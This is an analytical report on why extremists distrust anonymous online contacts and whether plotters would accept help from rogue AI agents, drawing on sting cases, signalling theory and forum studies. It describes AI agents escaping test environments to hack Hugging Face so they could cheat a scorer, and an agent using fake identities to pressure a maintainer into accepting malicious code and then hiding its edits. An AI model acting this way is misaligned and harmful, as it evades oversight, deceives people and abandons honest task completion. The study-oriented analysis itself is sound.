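# Extremists' distrust of anonymous online contacts and whether they would work with unknown AI agents

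## Informants, stings and the question about AI agents

Police and security services have long tried to learn about political violence from the inside, either by recruiting members of a group or by sending in their own staff. An informant is a private person who secretly reports to the authorities, often for pay or for leniency in a criminal case. An undercover officer works for the police or a security service and hides that from the suspect. In a sting, officers or informants pose as accomplices, suppliers or leaders to gather evidence. Much of this work now takes place online, where somebody planning an attack may know a contact only as an account name. The contact may be a genuine handler, meaning a person or system that directs, advises or supplies someone who is to carry out an act. It may also be a decoy, meaning a person or software run by the authorities that pretends to be an accomplice.

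AI systems can now work online for days without human direction, and in July 2026 some did so in ways that the organisations testing them had not approved. If such a system offered to help with an attack, the person it approached would have to decide whether to trust a stranger that might be an officer, an AI system acting on its own, or an AI system working for an officer.

### How an online sting runs

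The US Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992) define an undercover employee as any employee of the FBI, or of a police force working under its direction, who hides that relationship behind a cover identity. More than three separate contacts with a suspect generally count as an undercover operation, which needs written approval from the head of the local field office. Proposals go to FBI headquarters if they carry a significant risk of violence, or if the government would supply something essential to the crime that the suspect could not reasonably get elsewhere. The guidelines do not cover foreign intelligence and counterintelligence cases, so they do not govern every terrorism investigation.

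The FBI calls an informant a "confidential human source". *The Attorney General's Guidelines Regarding the Use of FBI Confidential Human Sources*, issued by the Department of Justice in 2006, requires agents to record each source's motive, criminal history and any benefits offered in return. Plotters have to worry about fellow members as well as strangers, because an informant may be a real member of the movement who changed sides after an arrest.

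The law on entrapment limits stings. Entrapment occurs when the state induces someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed, though courts in different countries test for it differently. Defendants may argue entrapment, which is one reason a suspect's own words and initiative matter so much to prosecutors.

Recent American cases involving supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group, follow a common pattern. An undercover investigator makes contact, the suspect describes his beliefs and plans to someone he takes for a fellow supporter, and he then does something that prosecutors can bring to court. In mid-October 2025, according to the Department of Justice, an undercover employee of the New York City Police Department noticed a social media account that investigators later linked to John Michael Garza Jr., a 21-year-old in Texas. On 22 December, prosecutors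 allege, Garza brought bomb-making materials to a meeting and gave them to an undercover agent he believed was an ISIS "brother". Officers arrested him shortly after he left.

Some of these cases take weeks and others months. The Department of Justice alleges that Christian Sturdivant of North Carolina began messaging an "online covert employee" on 12 December 2025, and he was under arrest by the end of the month. The FBI had opened its investigation only after learning that he was already in touch with an undercover agent, according to the Department's announcement of his indictment. The case of Mohamed Sagha of New Jersey took about eight months. Sagha met a confidential source online in or around October 2025, according to *USA v. Sagha, Mohamad*, the Investigative Project on Terrorism's summary of the court file. The Department of Justice (2026) alleges that he also took part, until June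 2026, in chat groups where ISIS supporters discussed attacks on American targets.

In a fourth case, Ammaad Akhtar of California has pleaded guilty. He talked online from February 2025 with a contact controlled by law enforcement and sent money several times, according to *California Man Charged with Attempting to Provide Material Support to ISIS*, a notice from MCAC, Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre. He later met an undercover FBI agent and handed over $400 in cash, two loaded guns and six magazines of ammunition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Man who plotted attack on alleged IDF soldier pleads guilty*.

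All four men were charged with attempting to provide material support to a foreign terrorist organisation. An attempt does not require a genuine recipient, so the fact that ISIS received nothing is no defence. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *NJ Man Arrested For Plotting Terror Attack For ISIS* (2026).

Accepting help is therefore riskier for the plotter than refusing it. A genuine contact can offer money, materials, instruction or a sense of belonging to something larger, but a decoy can offer the same things, and accepting them may lead to two decades in prison. A plotter who refuses loses only the help. That loss matters most to people who cannot manage alone, so they face the hardest choice about an unknown helper. Signalling theory, which studies which signs an impostor can easily fake, addresses how they ought to weigh a contact's signs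 of good faith. The cases above cannot settle how people weigh those signs in practice, because people who ignored an officer's message do not appear in indictments.

### Acting alone to escape informants

Some movements responded to infiltration by advising followers to do without contacts altogether. The best-known statement of this advice is "Leaderless Resistance", an essay that Louis Beam, a former Ku Klux Klan leader from Texas, published in 1983 and reissued in 1992. Beam credited the idea to Ulius Amoss, a former American intelligence officer. Amoss had proposed it in the early 1960s as a way to resist a Communist takeover of the United States, and Beam adapted it for use against the federal government.

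Beam argued that when an organisation is a pyramid, with leaders at the top and members below, a single informant can expose many other members, and arrests at the top can stop the whole organisation. Small cells that take orders from a centre are somewhat safer, but the authorities can still find the centre. He proposed having no centre, with individuals and very small groups sharing an ideology, taking their cues from public events, and acting without reporting to anyone.

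People who follow Beam's advice and report to nobody also get no training, money or second opinion from anybody. Read strictly, the advice rules out an anonymous AI agent along with every other stranger. But it also leaves people isolated and short of the kind of help an agent could give, and someone who avoids human confidants may not think of software as a confidant at all. Beam wrote long before AI agents existed, and his essay does not settle whether his readers would work with one.

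### What a rogue AI agent would be

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that can use tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. A rogue AI agent acts online over long periods outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described an early version of the idea in July 2023, calling it "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts that METR had in mind agents that could gather resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. Such an agent might earn money through freelance work or cybercrime and spend it on more computing power. In 2024 METR developed this into a "rogue replication" threat model,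 which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Such an agent could well have reasons to deal with people, since it would need income and might need physical things done that software cannot do.

Models were some way from posing this threat when METR described it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put the requirement at tasks lasting weeks, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released that year, could still complete software tasks of only a little over two hours about half the time. The gap has since narrowed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported tests in which agents broke into a server and installed a working copy of a language model on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, while Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded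 in 81%. Both copied another company's freely downloadable model rather than themselves. One such downloadable model did copy itself, along a chain of machines on three continents in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

These tests measured the agents' ability to replicate, not their inclination to do so. Air and colleagues instructed the agents to replicate, and each target server had a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit and no further defences.

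### Two incidents in July 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 moved the discussion partly out of the laboratory. The larger one began when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with their usual safeguards reduced and no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. They exploited flaws in that system to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

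METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the episode on OpenAI's premises. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Many of the agents had test problems with no solution, and the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

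The length of time the agents stayed anonymous matters most for trust. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model powered it, or even whether the model was commercial or one that anyone could download. Its security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and still could not tell who was behind the agents. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that they were its own. A plotter exchanging messages with an unknown agent would have much less evidence of who was behind it.

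The second incident was smaller, but agents approached people directly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

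AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the agent had not escaped. The institute found no evidence that harm resulted, and it could not establish how far the agent had treated the exercise as fiction. But nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It did so in pursuit of an ordinary goal, using a kind of deception familiar to infiltrators.

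The deception also failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. This is weak evidence that people can be wary of an unknown agent's approach, because software developers routinely check strangers' code and AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Neither incident involved extremists. The agents were trying to complete tests, and the people and firms they affected worked in software. The incidents also didn't produce a fully rogue agent, since the agents were running in evaluations that their operators could stop. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes AI systems breaking out of their test environments and into other people's, which has already happened, from a full escape, which remained hypothetical as of October 2026.

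Experts disagree about how near that is. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away. She also quotes Vishal Misra, a computing professor, who objects that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blames lax security. Misra's objection matters less to someone who is messaging an agent that uses a false name, because the problem of trust is the same whether the agent has its own agenda or is pursuing a badly specified task.

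Nobody has publicly documented a plotter working with a rogue AI agent, so any judgement about how plotters would behave has to rest on indirect evidence. The first question is whether the distrust that informants and stings have bred among extremists would limit their cooperation with an anonymous AI agent. The second is whether the authorities could pose as such agents. They could build on police trials of AI personas, which are invented online identities whose messages a language model writes for a human operator.

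## When a plotter should trust an unknown contact: the theory

Someone offered help with an attack can judge the contact's loyalty only from what the contact says, knows or has done, and an infiltrator will try to produce the same signs of loyalty.

### The recruiter's dilemma

Hegghammer (2013), in *The recruiter's dilemma*, applied signalling theory to terrorist groups that need new members but fear infiltration. Police can catch a recruiter who approaches the wrong stranger, and the whole organisation suffers if a new member is an informant. Hegghammer therefore treated recruitment as a trust game, in which one player chooses whether to rely on another, who can then honour that trust or exploit it.

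The recruiter wants people who are willing to fight, loyal and careful. He can't observe these qualities directly, so he has to rely on signs that tend to accompany them. Hegghammer calls this the primary trust dilemma. The secondary dilemma is that spies and adventure-seekers can work out which signs he wants and imitate them. According to the theory, he should look for costly signals, which are too hard or risky for an impostor to produce but not for a genuine ally. A sign that is equally hard for both doesn't help him tell them apart. In Hegghammer's example, a battle wound from Afghanistan is better evidence of commitment to jihad than a statement praising Osama bin Laden, because anyone can make the statement.

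Much of this framework comes from Diego Gambetta, a sociologist known for his work on the mafia. His *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) deals with people who cannot advertise openly for partners or go to court when a partner cheats them. Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010) explains that criminals are a useful hard case because they have strong incentives to lie and little credibility, so whatever lets them trust one another should also work in easier settings. Gambetta distinguished between features people are born with, by-products of the life they have led, and symbolic signs such as statements, gestures and dress. Symbolic signs are usually the easiest to fake, and a text conversation with an anonymous account contains little else.

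Criminals can also make a promise believable by giving a partner some hold over them. *A matter of mistrust*, an article by the sociologist Paolo Campana for Canada's national police, the RCMP, describes a study of two mafia groups whose telephones Italian police had tapped. The study covered about 1,400 contacts among 51 members of a Neapolitan group and 295 contacts among 22 members of a Russian one. Members who were related, or who shared compromising information, cooperated more often. Campana compares both ties to the old practice of exchanging hostages, because each gives members more to lose from betrayal.

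### Al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia

Hegghammer tried out the framework on al-Qaeda on the Arabian Peninsula, which fought the Saudi state between 2002 and 2006. He gathered recruitment stories from the group's magazines, films and obituaries, and from Saudi media interviews with captured members. This gave him a list of 260 people, including a core of the 69 most active and best known.

He found no evidence that the group recruited anyone over the internet, although it used the internet heavily. It ran websites, posted on radical forums and published two magazines that printed the editors' email addresses. When supporters wrote in offering to join, the leaders apologised that they could not accept and encouraged people to form their own cells. In May 2004 the group's leader wrote that those who wanted to fight should not wait for permission. One man grew so frustrated at finding no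 collaborators that he carried out an attack alone.

The recruiters mostly met new people face to face, and they preferred candidates who had already made sacrifices. At least 38 of the 69 core members had fought abroad. A recommendation from a trusted veteran also helped. Hegghammer uses the same reasoning to explain why they did not recruit online, writing that "talk is cheap and cyber-talk is cheaper".

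The evidence for this explanation is uneven, because propagandists and a hostile government produced most of the sources and no recruiter described his own methods. The group may also have had online recruits whose obituaries did not mention how they were recruited. Hegghammer rejected fear of online tracking as an alternative explanation because the group used the internet for so many other purposes. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since publishing a magazine exposes a group less than arranging to meet a stranger does.

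Not every extremist will be as cautious as the Saudi recruiters, who had volunteers to choose from and a whole organisation to lose. An isolated plotter may have only one offer of help and may be risking only himself. He is also judging a potential helper rather than a potential member. Hegghammer's later study of jihadist forums is a better guide to ordinary supporters. The recruiters' distrust did not in itself prevent violence, because the leaders told rejected volunteers to act without the organisation.

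### A threshold for trusting a stranger

According to *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001), the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1990 that a person should trust another when the expected gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss.

Applying the rule to a plotter takes three quantities. Let B be the gain from genuine help, L the loss from arrest, and q the probability that the contact is a decoy. Refusing the offer counts as zero. Cooperation then pays only if

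(1 − q) × B > q × L,

which rearranges to

q < B / (B + L).

This application to plotters is an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented. No study has measured them.

Suppose that arrest is nine times as bad as genuine help is good, so that L = 9B. The threshold is then B/10B, or 10%. A plotter who puts the chance of a decoy at 30% should refuse, even though the contact is probably genuine, because the expected loss is 2.7B and the expected gain is only 0.7B. A minority of decoys can therefore be enough to make a plotter refuse unknown contacts. At that rate, a plotter who follows the rule will turn away seven genuine helpers for every three decoys.

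A sign of good faith can justify trusting a contact if genuine contacts are much more likely than decoys to be able to give it. Suppose that 70 of 100 contacts are genuine and 30 are decoys. If 80% of the genuine contacts and 40% of the decoys can give the sign, then 56 genuine contacts and 12 decoys will do so. The chance that a contact who gives the sign is a decoy is then 12 in 68, or about 18%. That is lower than the original 30%, but the plotter should still refuse. If only 10% of the decoys can give the sign, the chance falls to 3 in 59, or about 5%, and cooperating is worth the risk.

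Genuine contacts behave the same way in both cases, which differ only in how hard the sign is for a decoy to produce. With these starting odds, the sign has to be almost four times as common among genuine contacts as among decoys to be worth acting on.

Combining weak signs helps less than it seems to, because the signs are seldom independent. A decoy with the skill and budget to fake one can probably fake another. If two signs were independent, and each could be given by 80% of genuine contacts and 40% of decoys, together they would bring the chance of a decoy to just under 10%. A more demanding sign also counts against honest contacts who cannot give it. In the example where only 10% of decoys can give the sign, 41 contacts fail to give it, and 14 of those are genuine.

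James objects that Coleman's rule takes the probability of betrayal as given and leaves out alternatives to trusting, such as checking up on the other person. Both gaps matter here because the number of decoys depends on what the police expect plotters to do, and a suspicious plotter can investigate before deciding.

### Where the share of decoys comes from

Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, fills both gaps with a model of people who pretend to belong to a group, such as a teenager with a fake driving licence or an IRA member posing as a civilian. The target meets somebody who shows the signs of belonging to the group, and must decide whether to investigate. In many of Fearon's examples the state is the target, but with police decoys the plotter is the target and the police are the impostors.

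Investigating costs the target an amount d, missing an impostor costs l, and an impostor under investigation still gets through with probability p. The target should investigate when the share of impostors among those showing the right signs is greater than

d / (l × (1 − p)).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that missing a decoy is 50 times as bad for the plotter as the trouble of making a check. If checks catch half of all decoys, they are worthwhile once decoys exceed 4% of contacts, but if they catch only one in twenty, decoys must exceed 40%. An anonymous account offers little to check, so a plotter may rationally skip the check even when decoys are fairly common.

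When targets don't check their contacts, impersonation is easy and spreads. As it spreads, targets start checking, which makes it less attractive. In the middle range of the model, where targets check some people but not everyone, the share of impostors settles at exactly the level where targets start to investigate. That share therefore depends on how much targets care about catching impostors and how well they can catch them, not on how much impostors stand to gain. If a missed impostor would do more damage, fewer people attempt the deception, because targets are quicker to check.

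Within that middle range, cheaper software decoys lead plotters to check contacts more often, but do not make up a larger share of those contacts. They do make up a larger share when plotters check nobody or everybody. AI could push plotters towards checking everybody, because armed militants may kill an infiltrator they expose, while the operator of an exposed online decoy loses an account.

The model assumes that both sides know roughly how common impostors are, but real plotters do not. It also assumes that the target must either investigate the other person or accept them as genuine. For someone weighing an offer of criminal help, walking away is the obvious alternative, so Coleman's threshold is still needed alongside Fearon's.

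Impostors often fail in practice. In a review of *Fight, Flight, Mimic*, a later collection on impersonation in violent conflicts, Krakowski attributes this to the screeners' extensive local knowledge, but notes that most of the book's evidence is anecdotal. Local knowledge helps much less in screening an AI agent, because it has never lived anywhere.

### An AI agent as the unknown contact

A contact that introduces itself as an AI system that has escaped its developer's control is claiming both that it is software and that nobody lawful is running it. Even if the plotter becomes confident that it is software, the police may be running it, because they can use the same kind of software. If every genuine rogue agent and every decoy can prove that it is software, a plotter who saw a 30% chance of a decoy before the proof should still see a 30% chance after it.

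Such proof would lower the chance that a contact is a decoy if many decoys were officers who typed their own messages and could not pass as machines. If half the 30 decoys in the earlier example were such officers, ruling them out would leave 15 decoys among 85 contacts, or about 18%, which is still above the threshold. The benefit would shrink as police adopted AI personas.

The second claim is much harder to establish. Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs who was behind the July 2026 attack, and a genuine rogue agent would struggle to give a plotter better evidence. The hard-to-fake signals that the Saudi recruiters valued came from years of human risk-taking and from acquaintances who could vouch for a person. A language model can easily write any biography. It has no relatives and no fear of prison, so the hostage-like ties described in Campana's RCMP article would bind only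 the human partner. Useful help would not prove that the agent was genuine, because decoys offer it too. A genuine agent would therefore often resemble the 14 honest contacts who cannot give the sign.

The rarity of genuine rogue agents also makes them harder to trust. If five of them offer help to would-be attackers, and the police run one decoy that contacts as many people as each agent does, one contact in six (about 17%) comes from a decoy. That is already too many for a plotter who will accept at most a 10% chance of dealing with a decoy. With twenty decoys, the share rises to 80%. Fraudsters posing as rogue agents would add to the plotter's risk, although he would stand to lose money to them rather than be arrested.

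However, genuine agents might not stay rare, because a system that can copy itself could contact strangers on a large scale. If 1,000 copies and 50 police decoys each sent the same number of messages, fewer than 5% of contacts would come from decoys, and the rule would favour cooperation. But police can copy their software too, and although the theory shows that the ratio of genuine agents to decoys matters, it cannot predict what that ratio will be.

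An agent that approached people would also face a recruiter's dilemma, because the person replying might be an undercover officer. The agent could not go to prison, but exposure could lead someone to shut it down. If it offered money, it might attract the wrong people. Jeremy Weinstein's *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005) argues that rebel groups able to offer short-term rewards attract many opportunists with little commitment to the cause. Low commitment would matter less to an agent that needed only a small task done.

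### Deterring plotters or luring them

The threshold creates a conflict for the police. To deter plotters from accepting help, they should publicise their decoys, so that people believe the risk is above the threshold. But to lure a suspect into revealing a plot, they need him to believe the risk is below it, which calls for secrecy. Both approaches depend on what the plotter believes about the risk, so even a force with no decoys could deter people by persuading them that it had many.

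Police have tried both approaches against online crime. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of luring, which depended on secrecy. After the authorities seized AlphaBay, an online black market, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, unaware that Dutch police were monitoring its server.

Britain's National Crime Agency chose deterrence when it set up fake websites that appeared to sell DDoS attacks, which knock a website or internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. The agency announced in *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023) that the sites existed and that several thousand people had accessed them, but it refused to reveal how many sites there were or how long they had been running. Its stated aims included "undermining trust in the criminal market", and it said future customers of such sites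 "can't be sure who is actually behind them". Revealing that decoys exist while hiding their number lets customers imagine a high value for q.

Vu and colleagues tracked visits to the fake sites and discussion on a large hacking forum. The agency had prepared the sites ahead of an international operation in December 2022 that seized 49 web addresses belonging to the largest genuine services. The seizures left fewer real sellers, so the decoys made up a larger share of those remaining. The decoys drew 7,001 visits over about two months, with a peak of 1,234 on 30 December, but traffic mostly died down after about a week. On the forum, users warned one another about fake sites and talked more about the risk of arrest. Five years earlier, discussion there had mostly been about how little skill and capacity the British police had.

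The number of attacks fell after the December seizures but recovered within about six weeks, and a second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect. Sites that reopened under new addresses received 80–90% less traffic than their predecessors, and Vu and colleagues infer that a smaller, more committed group of customers stayed. The effect of the decoys cannot be separated from that of the seizures, arrests and warning advertisements in the same campaign. The customers were also very different from terrorists. Many were probably teenagers, and the service cost a few dollars a month. If the pattern applies to terrorists at all, it suggests that publicity deters less committed people more than determined ones.

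An experiment on computer security provides some support for publicity. More than 130 professional testers tried to break into a network. The organisers varied whether the network contained decoys and, separately, whether they warned the testers that it might. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues found in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* that real decoys combined with a warning changed the attackers' behaviour the most. However, a detective who needs evidence for a trial may not be content, as a network's defender would be, if an intruder merely slows down or gives up.

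In an RCMP article, Campana recommends a different way to spread distrust, in which police occasionally seize drugs at random and say nothing about it, so that the criminals wonder which of their partners is to blame. This works on people who already have partners. Somebody considering a first contact with an AI agent has no partners to suspect and would have to learn about decoys from the news.

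In practice, deterring plotters and luring them conflict only partly. A sting that ends in a public prosecution also warns other plotters, because it reveals the method. Plotters also differ in their thresholds, meaning the highest chance of a decoy they will accept. If publicity leads everyone to put that chance at 30%, a person for whom arrest is nine times as bad as help is good will refuse. A person who weighs the two equally has a threshold of 50% and will still accept. Police could then deter the first person and catch the second, if the second actually meets a decoy.

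### Plotters who do not calculate

This reasoning assumes that people weigh gains and losses roughly as Coleman described, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Kaehler and Bolle (2006), in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta‐studies*, pooled earlier trust experiments and could not confirm Coleman's rule. Their own experiment, which used a wider range of gains and losses, supported it.

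Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, suggest a reason for such results: people give the probability of betrayal little weight unless they see it as a number. In their first study, 244 Americans played 24 rounds of a trust game. One group decided whether to trust and only afterwards estimated how many partners would repay that trust. A second group made its estimate before each decision, and a third received the percentage from the experimenters. For each percentage-point rise in the expected share of trustworthy partners, the odds of trusting rose by less than 1% in the first group, about 6% in the second and 13.5% in the third. All three groups trusted about equally often overall.

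Nobody tells a plotter the odds, so he is closest to the first group and may pay more attention to what he could gain or lose than to how likely each outcome is. This could make him too trusting if the offer of help is vivid, or too fearful if he has just read about somebody's arrest. The participants were playing for small sums, not risking decades in prison, so the experiment is better evidence about how people think than about how a plotter would choose.

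Loneliness changes the payoffs themselves, because a lonely plotter enjoys conversation and sympathy even from a decoy that cannot deliver an attack. If C is the value of that company, cooperation is worthwhile when q is below (B + C)/(B + L). With L still at 9B, company worth twice as much as the practical help raises the threshold from 10% to 30%. Someone isolated enough could sensibly keep talking to a contact he strongly suspected.

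Impulsive people may give little weight to an arrest that lies weeks or months away, which also raises the threshold. If a plotter counts the loss at half its real size, a threshold of 10% becomes about 18%. A person who expects to die in the attack may not fear prison at all, but arrest would still prevent the attack. That loss is much greater for somebody whose plan might have worked without help than for somebody who could do nothing alone. By this reasoning, the people readiest to accept an unknown agent's offer would be those who fear arrest least and can do least by themselves.

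Finally, plotters seldom decide all at once whether to trust a contact. Answering a message seems to risk almost nothing, so even a wary person may do it, and each later step can look small compared with the one before. The rule would permit many of these steps if the plotter judged each one separately. But the potential losses add up, because a decoy keeps a record of the whole conversation and prosecutors can use all of it.

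## What studies of extremist forums show about distrust

Members of extremist forums deal with strangers every day and know that some may work for the police, so studies of these forums show how people handle this risk in practice. The studies describe three reactions. Members may voice suspicion by warning of infiltrators or accusing one another. They may avoid particular tasks, such as discussing an attack, while still sharing propaganda, or they may leave. These reactions do not always occur together, since people can complain constantly about informants and still find accomplices.

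### Arabic-language jihadi forums, 2006 to 2011

After studying Saudi recruiters, Hegghammer examined ordinary supporters in *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, a chapter based on openly available material from Arabic-language forums between 2006 and 2011. He found that distrust was high, direct recruitment was rare, and trust declined as policing of the forums increased. In 2014 people still used the forums, but mainly to share propaganda and argue about ideology, not to recruit or coordinate operations.

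Most of this evidence concerns users voicing suspicion and avoiding tasks. There is less evidence that distrust drove them away from the forums. Torres-Soriano's *The Dynamics of the Creation, Evolution, and Disappearance of Terrorist Internet Forums* reports a Dutch intelligence estimate that jihadist websites had about 25,000 regular followers in around a hundred countries in 2010. People apparently kept visiting but became more selective about what they did there.

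Hegghammer attributes the distrust to the lack of non-verbal cues online, which makes it easier to pose as somebody else. Forum users were still fairly confident that propaganda was authentic, because established media outlets vetted it and the video formats were hard to fake. They also had some trust in one another, based on reputation systems and a few signs that took a lot of time to produce. An officer with other cases to work on would struggle to find that time. Software can produce such signs with little effort and can now generate video too, so these signs would be weaker evidence about an unknown contact today than they were in 2011.

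Hegghammer put the trend more strongly in a talk at Yale University. According to the Yale Daily News, he said distrust rose "to the point of paranoia" in the late 2000s and accusations became more common. Government agents posing as jihadists had lured some well-known forum members into plots that ended in arrest, which alarmed recruiters. One listener, Christopher Sullivan, suggested comparing jihadi forums with other kinds of forums, because the distrust might come from online communication itself rather than from policing.

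The decline over time counts against Sullivan's alternative, since a text conversation offered as few cues in 2006 as in 2011. But more than policing changed in that period. Several jihadi forums collapsed in 2010, and MEMRI, an organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media, reported that the sites then accused one another of collaborating with the enemy or harbouring its agents. Some of the rise in accusations may therefore reflect technical failures and feuds between forums.

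### The private messages of Ansar al-Mujahideen

*The Hidden Face of Jihadist Internet Forum Management* (Torres-Soriano, 2014) examines private messages from Ansar al-Mujahideen, a leading jihadist forum with about 5,500 registered users. Such messages can show what members say to each other in confidence, which public posts cannot. The messages came from the Spanish trial of the forum's webmaster, Faisal Errai, whom police arrested in August 2010. Errai had saved copies of the forum on a memory card and eventually told police where he had hidden it. The database held 13,018 entries from November 2008 to January 2010, and investigators translated about a thousand pages of material.

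The messages are full of suspicion. Administrators stepped in over security more often than over morals or doctrine. They delayed new applications, deleted links to unfamiliar sites, and restricted one user's access because his questions reminded them of an intelligence service.

Fear of arrest also kept members from helping to run the forum. One administrator explained that he could not get help with editing and uploading because "everyone is afraid they will end up in jail". These were modest tasks compared with taking part in an attack. Torres-Soriano concludes that infiltration and arrests made many members reluctant to take on more responsibility, which left the forum short of staff.

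Yet Errai was recruiting people for violence throughout. Once he considered a volunteer credible, he supplied contacts who could get the volunteer to armed groups in places such as Afghanistan, Chechnya and Somalia. He also connected people with complementary skills for attacks in Europe, including one planned in Belgium. He didn't know who the people helping him run the forum were or exactly where they were, and one of them turned out to live about 100 kilometres away.

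The forum's leaders were so suspicious that they deleted a post because the user had named his country. Yet Errai, who ran the forum, carelessly used his personal details to buy a web address for it, which led police to him.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Hegghammer's. He used open sources, which would miss recruitment that took place in private, and he described recruitment as rare, which still allows for some cases. Torres-Soriano does not count how many volunteers Errai turned away or how many refused him. The messages therefore show that distrust did not stop a determined organiser, but not how often it stopped other people.

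The case file is imperfect evidence. Investigators chose what to translate, and Errai had a motive to tell them what they wanted to hear, since he received a reduced sentence of six years for cooperating. Distrust was also only one of the forum's problems. A good server cost about $250 a month, which the administrators thought they could not afford, and repeated cyber-attacks knocked the site offline. According to a private conversation in the file, a man who managed servers for al-Qaeda's media network was so depressed after one wave of attacks that he stayed away from the forum.

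Some people have also earned trust entirely online. Torres-Soriano, who studied the main jihadi forums, writes that armed groups were constantly suspicious of forums and that few forums formed ties with them. But al-Qaeda in Iraq noticed the technical skill that Younis Tsouli, a young Moroccan in Britain, showed on several forums. He became a key figure in its online propaganda without ever meeting anyone from the group. His case is one of the closer parallels to a capable AI agent offering its services, although Tsouli had built a reputation first and the group wanted him for propaganda, not for an attack.

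### How other forums treat newcomers

*Suspicion and Selection* (David and Risius, 2025) compares two English-language forums using methods from ethnography, the close observation of a community's daily life. Incels.is is a strongly misogynistic forum for incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Stormfront is a white supremacist forum. Members of both were suspicious of newcomers, but the two forums treated newcomers very differently.

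Newcomers to Incels.is faced constant abuse, and their usernames stayed greyed out until they had written 500 posts. *Between Suspicion and Selection*, a summary of the research by David and Risius, quotes a member who called the abuse "a defence mechanism" and thought there would be more infiltration without it. The abuse eased when a newcomer showed a deep interest in the forum's ideology.

On Stormfront, some members suspected that a significant share of users were infiltrators or opponents. But they generally welcomed newcomers who introduced themselves, had the right ideology and could pass as white. David and Risius attribute the difference between Stormfront and the incels to the forums' aims. Stormfront's members wanted to convert as many white people as possible, so driving recruits away would have worked against that aim. The incels mainly wanted a refuge, so losing some genuine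 newcomers mattered less to them. The suspicion members voice is therefore a poor guide to how they will treat a stranger, which also depends on how much they want new people.

Neither forum could easily adopt the harsher tests that some offline groups use, such as making a recruit commit a crime. Even offline groups with ruthless methods have failed to keep infiltrators out. David and Risius recall that the leader of the Provisional IRA squad that hunted informers was working for British intelligence.

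The comparison covers only two forums and does not measure how many infiltrators or genuine recruits the screening removed. Many of the outsiders who worried the incels were users of other websites who came to mock them, not police officers, and a member who fears ridicule has much less at stake than one who fears prison.

In *Fascist aspirants*, Lee and Knott (2021) analysed 354 posts in which newcomers introduced themselves on Fascist Forge, a forum closer to violence. The forum was online for most of the period from May 2018 to early 2020 and promoted an extreme form of fascism that has inspired several groups with members involved in terrorism. About half of the newcomers said they wanted to talk to or meet other fascists, and 63 wanted to become more active or help form a local cell.

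Established members responded to newcomers with mockery, insults and quizzes on ideology. Newcomers then had to pass a written exam of 26 questions to enter a members' area. Most people who took the exam passed, and senior members later discussed making it harder in order to keep out "feds and journos". Members always suspected that people who spoke openly of carrying out lethal violence were federal agents. An AI agent that began by publicly offering to help with an attack would probably have met the same suspicion.

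Lee and Knott trace much of the hostility to another cause, the forum's elitist ideology, which rejected mass movements. Insults and exams also let members show off their knowledge and defend their rank. Tests of reading and patience are weak protection against infiltrators, since an officer with time to prepare can pass them easily and a language model can pass them even more easily.

Some Fascist Forge members came to think that the forum was too exclusive to grow. A separate study, VOX-Pol's *Examining the Developmental Pathways of Online Posting Behavior*, found that most people in violent right-wing forums, including Fascist Forge, stopped posting much sooner than people in generic right-wing forums. This is some of the most direct evidence of people leaving, but it does not show why they left. Possible reasons include fear of informants, abuse from other members, boredom and a move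 to private chats.

Lee and Knott could not verify the posters' identities. For ethical reasons they did not join under false names, so they saw only the public area. They note evidence that the forum's founder took part in recruitment interviews for The Base, a neo-Nazi group. The hostility in the public area may therefore have been the first stage of a private selection process.
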